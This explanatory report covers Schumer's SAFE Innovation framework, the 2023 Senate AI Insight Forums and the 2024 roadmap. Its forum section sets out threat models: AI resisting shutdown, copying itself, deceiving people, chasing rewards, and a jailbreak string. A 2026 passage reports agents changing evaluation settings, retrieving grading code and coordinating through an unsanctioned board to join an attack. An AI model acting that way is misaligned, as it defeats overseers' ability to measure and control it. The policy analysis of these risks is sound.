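# Chuck Schumer's SAFE Innovation Framework and the Senate AI Insight Forums

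## Schumer's route to AI policy and the SAFE Innovation framework

In June 2023 Chuck Schumer, then majority leader of the United States Senate, published the SAFE Innovation framework, which set out five aims for legislation on artificial intelligence (AI). SAFE stands for security, accountability, foundations and explainability, and innovation is the fifth aim. To turn these aims into legislation, Schumer convened the AI Insight Forums, nine closed meetings between senators and invited experts held from September to December 2023. In May 2024 he and three other senators published a roadmap of recommendations.

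Schumer, a Democrat from New York, has led his party in the Senate since 2017. He was minority leader until January 2021, majority leader until January 2025, and then minority leader again (U.S. Senate, *Majority and Minority Leaders*). On 1 December 2026 Senate Democrats elected him majority leader for the Congress that opens in January 2027, by 38 votes to 12 over Chris Van Hollen of Maryland (ABC News, *Chuck Schumer elected Senate majority leader, staving off challenge from Van Hollen*, 2026). Before 2023 his main work on technology was legislation to provide federal money for research and semiconductor factories.

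### Why the majority leader ran the process himself

The majority leader heads the larger party in the Senate and largely decides which bills reach the floor. This power rests mostly on custom. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Legislative Process on the Senate Floor* (2019), the presiding officer recognises the majority leader before any other senator, and the others let the leader propose which bill comes next. But senators can prolong debate on almost any bill, and ending debate normally takes 60 of the 100 votes. Unanimous consent is quicker, but a single senator can block it by objecting. Schumer's party held well under 60 seats in 2023, so he could give an AI bill floor time but could not pass it without Republican votes.

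A new bill usually goes first to the committee with jurisdiction over its subject, which studies it, amends it and more often than not lets it die. AI fits this system badly because it falls under several committees. When Schumer listed the chairs he would rely on for AI legislation, he named Maria Cantwell (commerce), Gary Peters (homeland security), Amy Klobuchar (Senate rules and elections), Mark Warner (intelligence) and Dick Durbin (judiciary). The Bipartisan Senate AI Working Group, the four senators who ran the effort, later said it was formed partly because AI "does not neatly fall into the jurisdiction of any single committee".

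Schumer could bypass the committees under Senate Rule XIV, which lets a senator place a bill directly on the calendar of measures ready for the floor. The Congressional Research Service notes that majority leaders often do this with complicated or high-profile bills drafted outside committee. However, a place on the calendar does not guarantee a vote or win the support of the bypassed chairs, whose influence Schumer had already seen on one of his own bills.

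### The Endless Frontier Act and the contest with China

In November 2019 Schumer told a conference of the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence that a new federal entity should spend $100 billion over five years on research into AI, quantum computing, 5G and similar technologies. The National Science Foundation, which funds basic research, then had a budget of $8.1 billion a year. Thomas (2019), in *Schumer Floats Proposal for Major New Research-Funding Entity*, reported that he justified the sum by citing rivalry with Russia and China. Schumer quoted Vladimir Putin's remark that whoever leads in AI will become "ruler of the world", and he used China's surveillance state to illustrate what a rival's leadership would mean. The plan would have funded research, students and test facilities without placing any duties on AI developers.

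Schumer turned the same idea into a bill with Todd Young, a Republican senator from Indiana. Schumer recalled in the Congressional Record's *CHIPS Act of 2022* (2022) that the two had talked in the Senate gym and that in 2019 he proposed they write something together. They introduced the Endless Frontier Act in May 2020 with two members of the House. The bill would have renamed the NSF the National Science and Technology Foundation, according to *Lawmakers Propose Dramatic Expansion of NSF to Boost US Technology* (Ambrose, 2020). Senate Democrats announced that the 2021 version would give a new NSF directorate $100 billion over five years for ten fields, including AI, and the Commerce Department another $10 billion for regional technology hubs.

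Ambrose (2021) reported that the bill's sponsors delayed reintroducing it because the leaders of key committees wanted significant changes, and some senators questioned whether Congress should transform the NSF at all. Schumer, by then majority leader, directed the committee chairs to draft a package on competition with China built around the Endless Frontier Act, and promised floor time that spring if the parties worked together. The Senate passed the result in June 2021. The House preferred a version that focused less directly on China and protected the NSF's work in basic science, and negotiations lasted a year. Subsidies of $52 billion for chip manufacturing saved the bill, as Thomas (2022) recounts in *Long-Awaited 'CHIPS and Science Act' Headed to Biden Following Congressional Drama*. The Senate passed the CHIPS and Science Act by 64 votes to 33 on 27 July 2022, and it became law in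 August.

Schumer took the CHIPS and Science Act as his model for AI. On the day of the Senate's first AI briefing in 2023, Senate Democrats published remarks in which he urged Congress to promote AI innovation "much like we did in CHIPS and Science". But he also wanted to restrain AI companies, and the act was no precedent for that. Some Republicans had dropped their party's long resistance to industrial subsidies because they worried about dependence on chips made in Asia and expected new factories in states such as Texas and Ohio. A law that restrains AI companies offers no such benefits, and opponents can easily cite fear of China as a reason to reject it.

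### The April 2023 announcement

On 13 April 2023, less than five months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, Schumer announced that he was preparing a "new regulatory regime" for AI. His office had circulated an outline among experts for months, but Insurance Journal (2023) reported that he had not yet drafted legislation. The outline, which Senate Democrats published in *Schumer Launches Major Effort To Get Ahead Of Artificial Intelligence*, had one firm requirement, that companies let independent experts review and test an AI system before releasing it to the public or updating it, and give users the results.

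Schumer based four guardrails on that disclosure and labelled them Who, Where, How and Protect. The first three would inform users and give the government the data it needed to regulate. Protect meant aligning AI systems with American values. The announcement did not specify what companies would have to disclose under Who, Where or How. Its stated purpose was to prevent "potentially catastrophic damage to our country", a goal that later versions put less bluntly.

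China had released its own approach to regulating AI that week, and Schumer called it a wake-up call. He had used the rivalry with China to argue for spending in 2019, and now he also used it to argue for regulation, saying that Beijing would write the rules for AI if the United States did not.

### The five aims

Schumer presented the finished framework on 21 June 2023 at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank. He said he had spent months talking with more than a hundred developers, executives, scientists, workforce experts and advocates. The CSIS (2023) transcript records his reasoning at length. Senate Democrats' *SAFE Innovation Framework*, a one-page summary, contains the official wording of the aims.

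Schumer defined security to cover both national defence and jobs. He feared that foreign autocracies, or domestic groups intent on extortion or political upheaval, would use American advances in AI for their own ends. On jobs, he said that AI was already disrupting how tens of millions of people earn a living. He said that people living pay cheque to pay cheque were most at risk, that trucking, manufacturing and energy production could be disrupted next, and that degrees would not protect people in coding, banking or law. He compared this to globalisation, which he thought had raised total wealth while tens of millions of jobs went abroad and Congress acted far too slowly to help.

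Accountability concerns what companies might do with AI to customers, workers and artists. Schumer's examples included firms that track children's movements or damage their self-image with advertising, and businesses that prey on people with addictions, money troubles or mental illness. He also cited racial bias in hiring and the use of creative work without credit or payment. The summary adds misinformation and liability, meaning who pays when an AI system causes damage.

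Schumer used "foundations" to mean the foundations of democracy. The summary would require AI systems to "align with our democratic values at their core". He was talking about which society's values a system should reflect, whereas researchers use "alignment" for the technical problem of making an AI system pursue the goals its designers or users intend. His immediate worry was the 2024 election, in which chatbots might try to sway millions of voters individually and campaigns might use convincing fake footage of their opponents. He also saw a danger that the Chinese Communist Party would set the norms for AI and that democracy would decline.

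Explainability means that a user can find out why an AI system gave a particular answer and where the answer came from. Schumer called it perhaps the greatest challenge, because he doubted that Congress could achieve the other aims if AI remained a black box.

Schumer put innovation first in his speech, calling it the "North Star", although it comes last in the framework's name and summary. He mostly asked questions about it: how far AI developers should cooperate and how far they should compete, whether the field needs federal tax breaks and spending, what the right balance is between private and open systems, and how government can keep a few big companies from shutting out the rest.

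He put innovation first because he saw it as the source of American strength, and he argued that safety served it because people who thought AI unsafe would turn against it, and progress would slow or stop. This argument ties the value of safety to public confidence, so it gives little reason to guard against dangers the public hasn't noticed. It also doesn't address what to do when a precaution, such as several months of testing, does slow a developer down. Schumer made a better case for regulation elsewhere in the speech, when he said that a company might not restrain itself voluntarily, especially while its rivals were free to skip the same precautions. Only a law would require all of them to take those precautions.

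The five aims do not clearly cover the possibility that people lose control of AI. A few weeks before the speech, scientists and technology executives had signed a public warning about the risk of extinction from AI (Fortune, 2023). Schumer mentioned "the risk of being unable to manage this technology altogether" and listed doomsday scenarios among the topics for the forums, but the dangers he described under security came from people who might have the technology.

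Schumer also offered no bill and proposed no regulator, penalties or legal definition of AI. A definition would determine whether a rule covered only the most capable models or also software that sorts job applications. He no longer mentioned the independent testing he had proposed in April, apart from a passing reference to rules on how AI is "audited". Axios reported that committee chairs would still have to propose the legislation, and that other lawmakers had introduced a bill the same day to have an expert commission study AI regulation. Asked for a timetable, Schumer said the work would take months rather than years. Asked about the European Union's AI Act and other foreign efforts, he said that none had caught the world's imagination and that most countries would follow a good American law.

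Daniel Zhang of Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence thought the vagueness was useful. He told TechTarget that the framework gave policymakers time to understand the technology and talk to the public before they turned to specific bills. The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, objected that Schumer had ignored existing law when he warned of "a total free for all". The institute was right about some of his examples, since racial discrimination in hiring was already illegal whether or not employers used software. The objection is weaker for fabricated campaign footage, which older statutes were not written to address.

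### What a law on explainability would have to settle

Suppose an employer uses an AI model to screen job applications and the model rejects one. Under the speech, the employer, as the system's user, should be able to ask why and get an answer in simple terms. The law would decide whether the applicant also gets a reason. Under the one-page summary, Congress would instead determine what information the federal government needs from developers and deployers, and what the public needs to know about a system. Such a statute could require the developer to file documents with an agency without requiring it to tell the rejected applicant anything.

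Congress would also have to decide what counts as an explanation. Schumer wanted users to learn the source of a sentence or an idea, but a language model builds its output from patterns across an enormous body of text, so often there is no single source. The model can also write a fluent reason for its choice that does not match the computation behind it. Congress could accept that reason, require proof that it is accurate, or require only a list of the factors that counted against the applicant. After the first Senate briefing, Schumer called explainability a "cutting-edge technological research question", in remarks that Senate Democrats published. Because the science was unfinished, Congress would also have to decide whether the employer must stop using a model when nobody can supply a good explanation, or may continue until research makes one possible.

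Trade secrets complicate enforcement. Schumer opposed forcing companies to reveal their algorithms, which he thought would stifle innovation and help adversaries. But an agency might need to see an algorithm, perhaps under a duty of confidentiality, to check whether an explanation was true. R Street proposed regulating outcomes instead of design. In the hiring case, a regulator could test whether the model turns down qualified applicants of one race more often than those of other races, without knowing how the model works. That would expose a biased system, but it would not help an individual applicant contest a mistaken rejection.

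### The working group and the summer briefings

Schumer relied on a working group of four to carry the framework forward: himself, Young, the Republican Mike Rounds of South Dakota and the Democrat Martin Heinrich of New Mexico. The summary describes the group as a "bipartisan gang of non-committee chairs". Its members could take up any subject without defending a committee's territory, and its even party split suited a Senate where an AI bill would need votes from both sides. But none of them ran a committee that could send an AI bill to the floor. Schumer had learned from the Endless Frontier Act how chairs respond to a leader's plan, and he repeatedly assured them that they remained in charge of the drafting. He wrote to his colleagues in July 2023 that the committees would continue "to serve as the key drivers".

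Before the speech, the four senators had already sent a letter, dated 6 June 2023, inviting all senators to three briefings, one on the state of AI, one on its frontier and how to maintain American leadership, and one on its use by the military and intelligence agencies. Schumer said that the Senate had never held a briefing on AI for all its members.

The first briefing, in June, covered the state of AI at the time. The second, on 11 July, was classified, and senators met in a secure room at the Capitol. Avril Haines, the director of national intelligence, and Kathleen Hicks, the deputy secretary of defence, were among the officials who briefed them on American and foreign military uses of AI. About 70 senators attended, according to Defense Daily's *Classified AI Briefing to Senators A 'Candid, Wake Up Call,' Schumer Says*. Afterwards Schumer called for closer work with the defence and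 intelligence agencies and repeated that comprehensive legislation was months away, the law firm Akin Gump reported in *Senate Convenes Second and Third AI Briefings* (2023). At the third briefing, on 26 July, government researchers described where the technology was heading. Senator Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, told the Washington Examiner that the panel had discussed AI's "tremendous positive benefits" and, "overwhelmingly", the need to invest (*Senators hear from government officials at Schumer's third briefing on AI*, 2023).

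## The nine AI Insight Forums and the session on catastrophic risk

The AI Insight Forums ran from 13 September to 6 December 2023 and were closed to the public and the press. Company executives, academics, union leaders, civil rights advocates and think-tank analysts debated one another while senators listened. According to the Bipartisan Senate AI Working Group, its four members moderated the forums and invited every other senator. Lazzaro (2023), in *2023's most pleasant surprise*, counted 165 guests over the series.

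At the first forum, senators in the audience could question the guests only in writing, as CryptoSlate's *Elizabeth Warren criticizes upcoming closed-door AI summit between senators, tech leaders* reported. The rules seem to have loosened later. Mike Capps, who runs the software company Howso and attended the seventh forum, told Lazzaro that senators asked strong, well-informed questions and that about 80 congressional staff took notes.

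The Senate published remarks by Schumer and statements that guests had written beforehand, but it never released a full record of the discussions. The most detailed account of the meetings is Miller's *US Senate AI 'Insight Forum' Tracker* (2023), which draws on guest lists, the published documents and interviews with participants for the news site Tech Policy Press.

### The first forum

Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Bill Gates were among the 22 guests at the forum on 13 September 2023, which more than 65 senators attended. Each guest spoke for three minutes on a topic of their choice, and then Schumer and Rounds led a discussion (Jalonick and O'Brien, 2023, *Chuck Schumer says he asked Musk, Gates and others about whether to regulate AI*).

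Schumer asked whether government should have a role in regulating AI, and everyone raised a hand, but they disagreed about what that role should be. Some wanted a new agency, and others preferred existing bodies such as the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which develops technical standards. Arvind Krishna of IBM opposed the licences that other companies favoured. Musk and Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, raised existential risks, while Deborah Raji, a Berkeley researcher and the only academic invited, tried to draw attention to harms that AI was already causing.

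After the forum, Schumer described more agreement than that. In *Majority Leader Schumer Delivers Remarks Outside Of The Inaugural Senate AI Insight Forum*, he said it was clear that government should also help pay for innovation, for which one guest had suggested $32 billion, and that Congress must balance innovation against safeguards. The show of hands committed guests to little, since executives who wanted voluntary standards could raise their hands along with those who wanted licensing. But it was of some use at the second forum, where Schumer reminded guests of it. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, told Miller that it changed the question from whether to regulate to what to regulate and how.

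### The other subjects

Apart from the eighth forum, the later meetings covered the following subjects, and the details come from Miller except where another source is named.

- **24 October, innovation.** Industry guests concentrated on federal money for research. Alexandra Reeve Givens of the Center for Democracy and Technology thought this appealed to Schumer, who saw the forums as AI's version of the CHIPS and Science Act.
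- **1 November, the workforce.** Five of the 15 guests came from unions. Bonnie Castillo of National Nurses United wanted employers to have to show that AI tools are safe and fair.
- **1 November, high-impact uses.** Arvind Narayanan of Princeton warned that some products, such as software that judges job candidates from video, may not work for anyone, which is a separate problem from bias.
- **8 November, elections and democracy.** Guests disagreed about labelling AI-generated content. Amy Cohen, who represents state election directors, wrote that voters must be able to read a label without technical knowledge.
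- **8 November, privacy and liability.** Most guests agreed that whoever is best placed to prevent a harm should be liable for it.
- **29 November, transparency and copyright.** The actors' union wanted a federal right to one's own voice and likeness. The Motion Picture Association withheld support from a bill to create one until its sponsors strengthened the protections for free speech.
- **6 December, national security.** Only three of the 21 guests came from civil liberties groups or unions. In *Senator Schumer Closing Remarks* (2023), Schumer listed more federal money for defence AI as a point of consensus, although the union leader Matthew Biggs had warned against spending billions without strict oversight.

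### The dispute over closed doors

Elizabeth Warren, a Massachusetts Democrat on Schumer's leadership team, said that technology billionaires who wanted to lobby for favourable rules should do it in public. She told the Washington Examiner in *Schumer AI forum draws ire of Big Tech foes in the Senate* (2023) that senators at a hearing could ask them tough questions, sometimes under oath. Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, refused to attend what he called a "giant cocktail party for big tech". But Bernie Sanders and Ted Cruz, who also often attack technology companies, saw no harm in hearing from their executives. Young challenged the critics to name experts whom the working group had left out.

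The Center for AI and Digital Policy, a research and advocacy group, had already written to Schumer in June 2023, before he announced the forums, to object to the private briefings for senators, as VentureBeat noted. The group wanted public hearings and a public record of any risks that senators identified. Two of its leaders, Hickok and Rotenberg (2026), renewed the case in *The Next Senate Leader Must Avoid Closed-Door Hearings on AI* on 30 November 2026, the day before Senate Democrats elected Schumer majority leader. They pointed out that even the commission on the September 11 attacks held public hearings, and argued that secrecy had helped to stall legislation.

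Schumer thought committee hearings were too slow for AI and badly suited to it. He said the forums would "supercharge" the committees' work. Hearings revolve around senators' questions, but he wanted leading experts to talk to one another and look for solutions while senators "just listen". He wanted an "unvarnished" conversation at the first forum and said the public would see some of the later ones, according to the Washington Examiner's *Schumer claims 'some consensus' on AI legislation* (2023), but all nine stayed private. Capps thought this helped because nobody was performing for television.

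That is a reasonable argument for keeping cameras out, but a weaker one for releasing no transcript. Guests described the discussions to reporters anyway, so the public got a partial account that it could not check. The written statements show what guests wanted senators to believe, but not how anyone answered a challenge.

According to Miller's counts, about 60 per cent of the guests at the first forum came from prominent technology companies, while over the first six forums industry supplied 44 of 108 guests, civil society nearly 40 and academia 14. The complaint that industry dominated therefore fits the first and last forums much better than the series as a whole. However, about two-thirds of the Senate attended the first forum, whereas only two senators joined the four hosts for any part of the session on catastrophic risk.

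### The eighth forum

Schumer opened the morning of 6 December by asking 17 guests to give their "p(doom)" and "p(hope)" in 30 seconds or less. P(doom) is a person's estimate of the probability that AI ends in catastrophe. He asked about artificial general intelligence (AGI), which usually means a system that matches or surpasses people at most intellectual work.

Malo Bourgon, who heads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that studies how to make smarter-than-human AI safe, put his figure in double digits. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, rejected the question because the outcome, unlike the weather, depends on what people decide. He told Miller that the guests who answered zero were almost exactly those with a financial interest in AI.

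The U.S. Senate's *Statements From The Eighth Bipartisan Senate Forum On Artificial Intelligence* includes statements from 15 of the 17 guests, which allow a closer comparison of their arguments than thirty-second answers do.

#### How people might lose control

Bourgon (2023), in *Written statement of MIRI CEO Malo Bourgon to the AI Insight Forum*, began by predicting that developers would probably soon build systems that outperform people at most cognitive tasks. He cited a growing number of researchers who expected human-level AI within a decade, and perhaps within a few years. He expected progress to continue beyond that level. Once programmers automated chess, machines soon permanently surpassed the best human players, and Bourgon thought the same would happen with scientific research, persuasion and planning how to gain power.

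He then argued that nobody would know how to direct such a system. Developers design a learning algorithm, but the algorithm produces the model, which consists of trillions of numbers that its makers cannot interpret. They therefore can't reliably make a model pursue the goals they intend. A highly capable system with different goals could destroy people without hating them, just as humans have driven many species to extinction by pursuing aims that conflicted with those species' survival. Bourgon concluded that if developers build smarter-than-human AI with anything like the understanding they had in 2023, people will lose control of it, and the most likely result is human extinction. He said the systems of 2023 posed no such threat.

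The argument does not justify so certain a conclusion. Developers who cannot verify a system's goals have good reason to fear bad ones, but it does not follow that those goals will be bad enough to cause extinction. The argument would still support caution even if extinction were much less likely, and Bourgon told Miller that the exact number mattered little to him.

His proposals followed from the claim that nobody should build such systems yet. He wanted a federal office with power to license frontier models. Until that office existed, developers would have to test their models for dangerous capabilities and report the results to the government's new AI Safety Institute, which could halt development in a national security emergency. Training a leading model takes scarce, expensive chips, so he also wanted better enforcement of export controls and a registry of where advanced chips are,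 who owns them and what they are used for. Eventually, he wanted an international coalition to agree not to build smarter-than-human AI until scientists broadly agreed that it was safe. The coalition would confine frontier chips to a few monitored sites, with no exception for armies.

Yoshua Bengio of the University of Montreal, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on deep learning, wrote that all the academic research he knew of pointed to catastrophe as a distinct possibility. *Written Statement of Professor Yoshua Bengio* (Bengio, 2023) describes three ways a system could acquire harmful goals. A person could tell it to put its own survival first. Developers could fail to instil the limits they intended, as when researchers found a string of characters that made ChatGPT ignore its restrictions. Or a system trained with rewards could come to pursue the reward itself, and take control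 from its operators to secure it. In each case the system would have a reason to resist being switched off, and might copy itself to other computers or deceive people. Bengio added that organisations might also surrender control gradually by leaving more decisions to AI to keep up with competitors.

Bengio's main recommendation was to put the burden of proof on developers, as drug regulators do with pharmaceutical companies. A company would have to show that a potentially catastrophic model was safe before fully training or releasing it. The regulator would hold an off-switch and decide whether a powerful model could become open source, meaning free for anyone to download and modify. Russell (2023), in *Written Statement of Stuart Russell*, also put the burden on developers. He conceded that "safe" was too vague a requirement and proposed starting by forbidding specific behaviours, such as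 a system copying itself or breaking into other computers.

Unlike Bourgon, Bengio worried as much about who would control powerful AI as about humans losing control of it. He wanted several democracies to fund non-profit laboratories that would build safe AI to defend against dangerous systems. This would guard against one company or government gaining too much power, but it would also mean more organisations working on advanced AI while alignment remained unsolved. Bengio recognised this danger and warned against setting off a race.

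#### The case against the alarm

Andrew Ng, who runs the AI Fund and invests in AI companies, wanted the government to regulate what people do with AI instead of the underlying technology. He compared a model to an electric motor in *Written Statement of Andrew Ng Before the U.S. Senate AI Insight Forum* (Ng, 2023). A 100-horsepower motor can do more damage than a 2-horsepower one, but either can power a bioweapons laboratory, so governments regulate weapons and medical devices but not motors. He thought it was equally mistaken to judge a model's risk by the computing power used to train it. He wanted regulators to consider what an application does and how many people it reaches, with stricter rules for a chatbot with 100 million users than for a research project with 100.

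Ng saw no plausible path from AI to extinction. He complained that most arguments for such a path amount to saying that it could happen, which nobody can disprove. He suggested instead listing the steps that a catastrophe requires, estimating the probability of each and multiplying them. In his example, a leading AI system adopts a goal that involves wiping out humanity (less than 1 in 1,000), other leading AI systems fail to detect this and then raise the alarm or stop it (less than 1 in 100), and the rogue system gains the means to kill everyone (less than 1 in 100). That gives a risk of about 1 in 10 million over a century. Ng called the exercise hypothetical and its assumptions debatable, and asked Congress to fund NIST and other agencies to do it properly.

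Ng's method shows exactly where people disagree, which a p(doom) figure alone doesn't. But the result depends heavily on the inputs. Putting each step at 1 in 10 gives a risk of 1 in 1,000, which is 10,000 times higher than his. His example also covers only the case in which a single system turns on humanity, and leaves out the gradual surrender of control that Bengio described.

Hodan Omaar of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a technology policy think tank, objected to the language of "God-like AI". In her *Statement to the US Senate AI Insight Forum*, she recalled fears that the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva, would create a black hole and destroy the Earth. It did not, and she thought halting physics research to avoid that possibility would have been a mistake. The example shows that frightening predictions can be wrong, but it is not evidence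 about AI in particular.

Since senators could not know which experts were right, Omaar proposed an institute modelled on the search for extraterrestrial intelligence rather than asking them to dismiss the risk. The institute would define AGI, develop tests for it and plan whom to alert if it appeared. Companies would take part voluntarily. The proposal would cost little and would not require anyone to believe that AGI was near. But if Bourgon is right, detecting AGI only once it exists may be too late.

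Martin Casado, a partner at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, thought the alarm about AI was itself dangerous. In *Written Statement of Martin Casado* (2023), he argued that licensing would protect large companies from start-ups and help China catch up, and that open-source AI becomes safer because so many people can look for its flaws. He also wrote, incorrectly, that industry had "now solved" the problem of AI as a black box. Russell told the same forum that the internals of these models were largely impossible to understand. Three years later, Lindsey (2026) wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's interpretability team was moving away from trying to explain models completely because this had proved so difficult.

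The two camps disagreed mainly about whether a very capable model is dangerous in itself. Ng's comparison with motors works for a model that only answers questions, but less well for one that plans and acts for long periods, because a motor cannot pursue a goal that its owner did not choose. On open source, Casado and Ng saw public scrutiny as a protection, while Bengio stressed that nobody can monitor or recall a model once it has been widely copied. Ng and Casado suspected large companies of promoting fear to keep out competitors, but participants told Miller that the group quickly rejected this theory. Ng and Bourgon did agree that the government needed more money and expertise to study the risks.

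#### Two claims and the evidence of 2026

Bengio's claim about rewards has held up well. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, Højmark and colleagues (2026) took versions of an OpenAI model from different stages of training and taught each that its grader wanted one thing and its users or developers another. The later versions sided with the grader more often. According to OpenAI's account, quoted in Mowshowitz's *AI #195* (2026), five of the company's agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) ran commands on its research computers in July 2026, changed the settings of an evaluation and retrieved private grading code. They interfered with the people measuring them, much as Bengio had feared, but this fell far short of taking control of the company.

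Ng's assumption that other AI systems would catch a rogue one looks weaker. METR, which evaluates AI models, investigated a break-in that same month at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), METR found that about 1,200 OpenAI agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another had communicated on an unsanctioned message board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. These agents all came from one developer, and Ng had in mind a range of leading systems as well as human researchers, so the case does not refute him. But it shows that similar systems can fail together, and when many systems are built alike, it is hard to defend putting the chance that every other system fails at less than 1 in 100.

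### What Schumer took as agreed

In *Senator Schumer Opening Statement* (2023), Schumer told the guests that the aim was to discuss the risks in "concrete and sober terms", without causing panic, and to consider "what guardrails, if any" were needed. He asked whether AI could help someone create a deadly new pathogen, and whether other countries would slow the development of AGI if the United States did. He also asked the guests to drop the usual comparisons to electricity and nuclear power, saying that AI was not as harmless as the former but, in most applications, less dangerous than the latter. Afterwards he told reporters that the panellists had been calmer than many experts who warn about AI, according to the Washington Examiner's *'Doomsday' artificial intelligence*.

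He closed with four points on which he thought everyone could agree, published in *Senator Schumer Closing Statement* (2023). First, AI can bring enormous benefits but poses immediate and long-term risks if left unchecked. Second, competition among open-source developers could improve safety if the leading companies take a more modular and open approach. Third, the government must create and enforce guardrails to stop unscrupulous companies from starting a race to the bottom, and these should cover long-term risks as well as bias and misinformation. Fourth, alignment research is key to reducing existential risk, and the federal government should help ensure it happens quickly and in the United States.

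Probably not everyone agreed. Ng had just written that he saw no plausible path to extinction, and Bengio wanted to restrict open-source release of the most powerful models. Still, Schumer went further than in his June speech by naming existential risk and calling for enforceable rules against long-term dangers. He did not mention licensing, a regulator's off-switch or requiring developers to prove that their models are safe. Rounds said it was now up to the committees to choose which parts of the subject to take up, and Schumer expected them to begin writing legislation early in 2024.

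## The May 2024 Senate roadmap and why critics called it light

On 15 May 2024 the Bipartisan Senate AI Working Group published *Driving U.S. Innovation in Artificial Intelligence*, a 31-page roadmap for the committees that would have to write any law. About a third of it lists the people who attended the forums. The rest consists of recommendations, with no bill attached. Richards (2024) at the US Chamber of Commerce counted more than 80 recommendations. Schumer told reporters that bills should go forward individually as they became ready, with those on elections first, according to Axios (2024).

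The senators' choice of verbs shows how far they had agreed. They "support" some measures outright, mostly spending. On other subjects they encourage committees to "develop legislation", and for many rules that might restrain companies they only encourage committees to "consider" a law or "explore" the need for one. No recommendation could bind a developer by itself, so the roadmap is best judged by which duties the four senators wanted Congress to impose.

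### The money and the main proposals

The senators' most specific proposal was to raise federal spending on AI innovation outside defence to at least $32 billion a year "as soon as possible". They took the figure from the 2021 final report of the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, whose members came from industry and academia, as FedScoop noted. Schumer had proposed his $100 billion research plan at the commission's conference in 2019. To close the gap with current spending, the senators asked the Appropriations Committee to draft emergency funding. They gave no figure for defence, but Schumer said it could receive a similar amount, according to Roll Call's *Senate AI 'road map' potentially a dangerous detour, critics say* (2024).

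The money would pay for research across the government, prize competitions, and the parts of the CHIPS and Science Act that Congress had not fully funded. It would also pay for the National AI Research Resource, a programme to widen access to AI research, which the senators wanted Congress to authorise by passing the CREATE AI Act. Some would go to safety work, including the AI Safety Institute and testing facilities at NIST.

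On jobs, the senators wanted legislation to encourage retraining and welcomed a bill that would have the Bureau of Labor Statistics track the effects of automation. They also asked committees to consider making immigration easier for highly skilled scientists and engineers. They encouraged companies to consult workers, but did not take up the nurses' union's proposal that employers be required to prove that AI tools are safe and fair.

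The senators took their firmest regulatory position on privacy. They supported a "strong comprehensive federal data privacy law" that would cover consent, data security, data brokers and data minimisation, which means collecting no more personal information than necessary. But Schumer declined to endorse the leading bill, the American Privacy Rights Act, Axios reported. The senators also encouraged companies to adopt protections against false AI-generated content before the November election. They encouraged both committees and companies to advance watermarking, which marks content as AI-generated.

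The roadmap was more tentative about transparency. It recommended that committees consider rules on when companies must disclose their use of AI, provided that the rules "do not inhibit innovation". In 2023, Schumer had called explainability perhaps the greatest challenge, but the roadmap left committees to explore "if and when" a law should require it.

On liability, the senators asked committees to consider whether Congress needed new standards to hold developers, deployers and users accountable for harm. They did not endorse even the principle, accepted by most forum guests, that liability belongs with whoever can best prevent the harm. On copyright, they told committees to review reports from the Copyright Office and evaluate whether developers should have to disclose what is in their training data. They also asked committees to consider protecting people's voices and likenesses from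 unauthorised copying.

### Long-term risk and the testing of powerful models

Roll Call reported that the roadmap did not mention extinction. The word is missing, but in the introduction the senators listed "potential doomsday scenarios" among the risks that led them to form the group. They covered the most advanced AI in a single paragraph on AGI, in the national security section. There they asked committees to first define AGI and estimate how likely and how dangerous it would be, then develop a policy based on that analysis.

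The recommendations do not discuss people losing control of AI. They do not mention alignment research either, although five months earlier Schumer had called it key to reducing existential risk. The closest proposal is for legislation to advance research into the risks of AI capabilities and to give developers the tools to manage them.

On testing, the Bipartisan Senate AI Working Group encouraged companies to evaluate their systems in detail and not to release any that "cannot meet industry standards". This request was voluntary, and the industry may largely write those standards itself. The senators supported work on testing methods, including commercial audits and red-teaming, in which experts try to make a system misbehave. They also asked committees to develop a framework specifying when the law should require an evaluation before release. This was a retreat from Schumer's April 2023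 outline, which had required independent testing before release. The senators were firmer about the government's own purchases, for which they said it "must ensure appropriate testing".

The senators made one substantive choice, which was to favour regulating models by what they can do, with other measurements as stand-ins where capability tests are inadequate. Guests at the forums had disagreed about whether to use capabilities, computing power or uses as the basis for regulation. The senators' choice was closer to the position Bengio took at the eighth forum than to that of Ng, who wanted to regulate only applications. On open-source models, the senators asked only for an investigation of how open and closed releases differ.

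### Biological and cyber threats and export controls

The senators acknowledged that AI could increase the risk from bioweapons. They supported federal money to assess and reduce chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats that AI makes worse. They wanted to fund AI for chemical and biological synthesis, and safeguards against dangerous pathogens. They also asked committees to consider the recommendations of two expert commissions, including ways to keep adversaries from obtaining what they would need for an AI-assisted bioweapons programme. They did not propose requiring developers to check whether their models could help someone make a pathogen, a danger Schumer had raised at the eighth forum.

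The senators wanted legislation to strengthen American cyber capabilities with AI, and standards for using AI in critical infrastructure such as power grids. They supported work on security standards for AI systems and asked committees to explore whether companies and the government need a centre for sharing information about AI risks. But they did not propose requiring developers to protect their models from theft.

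Export controls differ from the other subjects because the Commerce Department already had binding powers over chips and software. The senators supported more staff and better technology for the bureau that enforces the controls. They asked committees to investigate whether the bureau needed new powers and whether security mechanisms built into advanced chips were feasible. For AI systems themselves, they wanted a framework for deciding "when, or if" to restrict exports, and another for deciding when a system would be so dangerous in an adversary's hands that the government should classify it, much as the Department of Energy protects nuclear secrets. Classification would be among the harshest controls a government could place on a company's product, but the senators asked only for criteria.

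### What the alternatives would have bound developers to do

A stronger rule was already in force. *Executive Order 14110* (Federal Register, 2023), which President Joe Biden signed on 30 October 2023, required companies that trained the most powerful models to notify the government and share their safety test results. The order did not make release depend on those results. A later president could also revoke it, and Donald Trump did so on 20 January 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. The working group did not recommend writing the reporting duty into a statute, which a president could not have cancelled alone.

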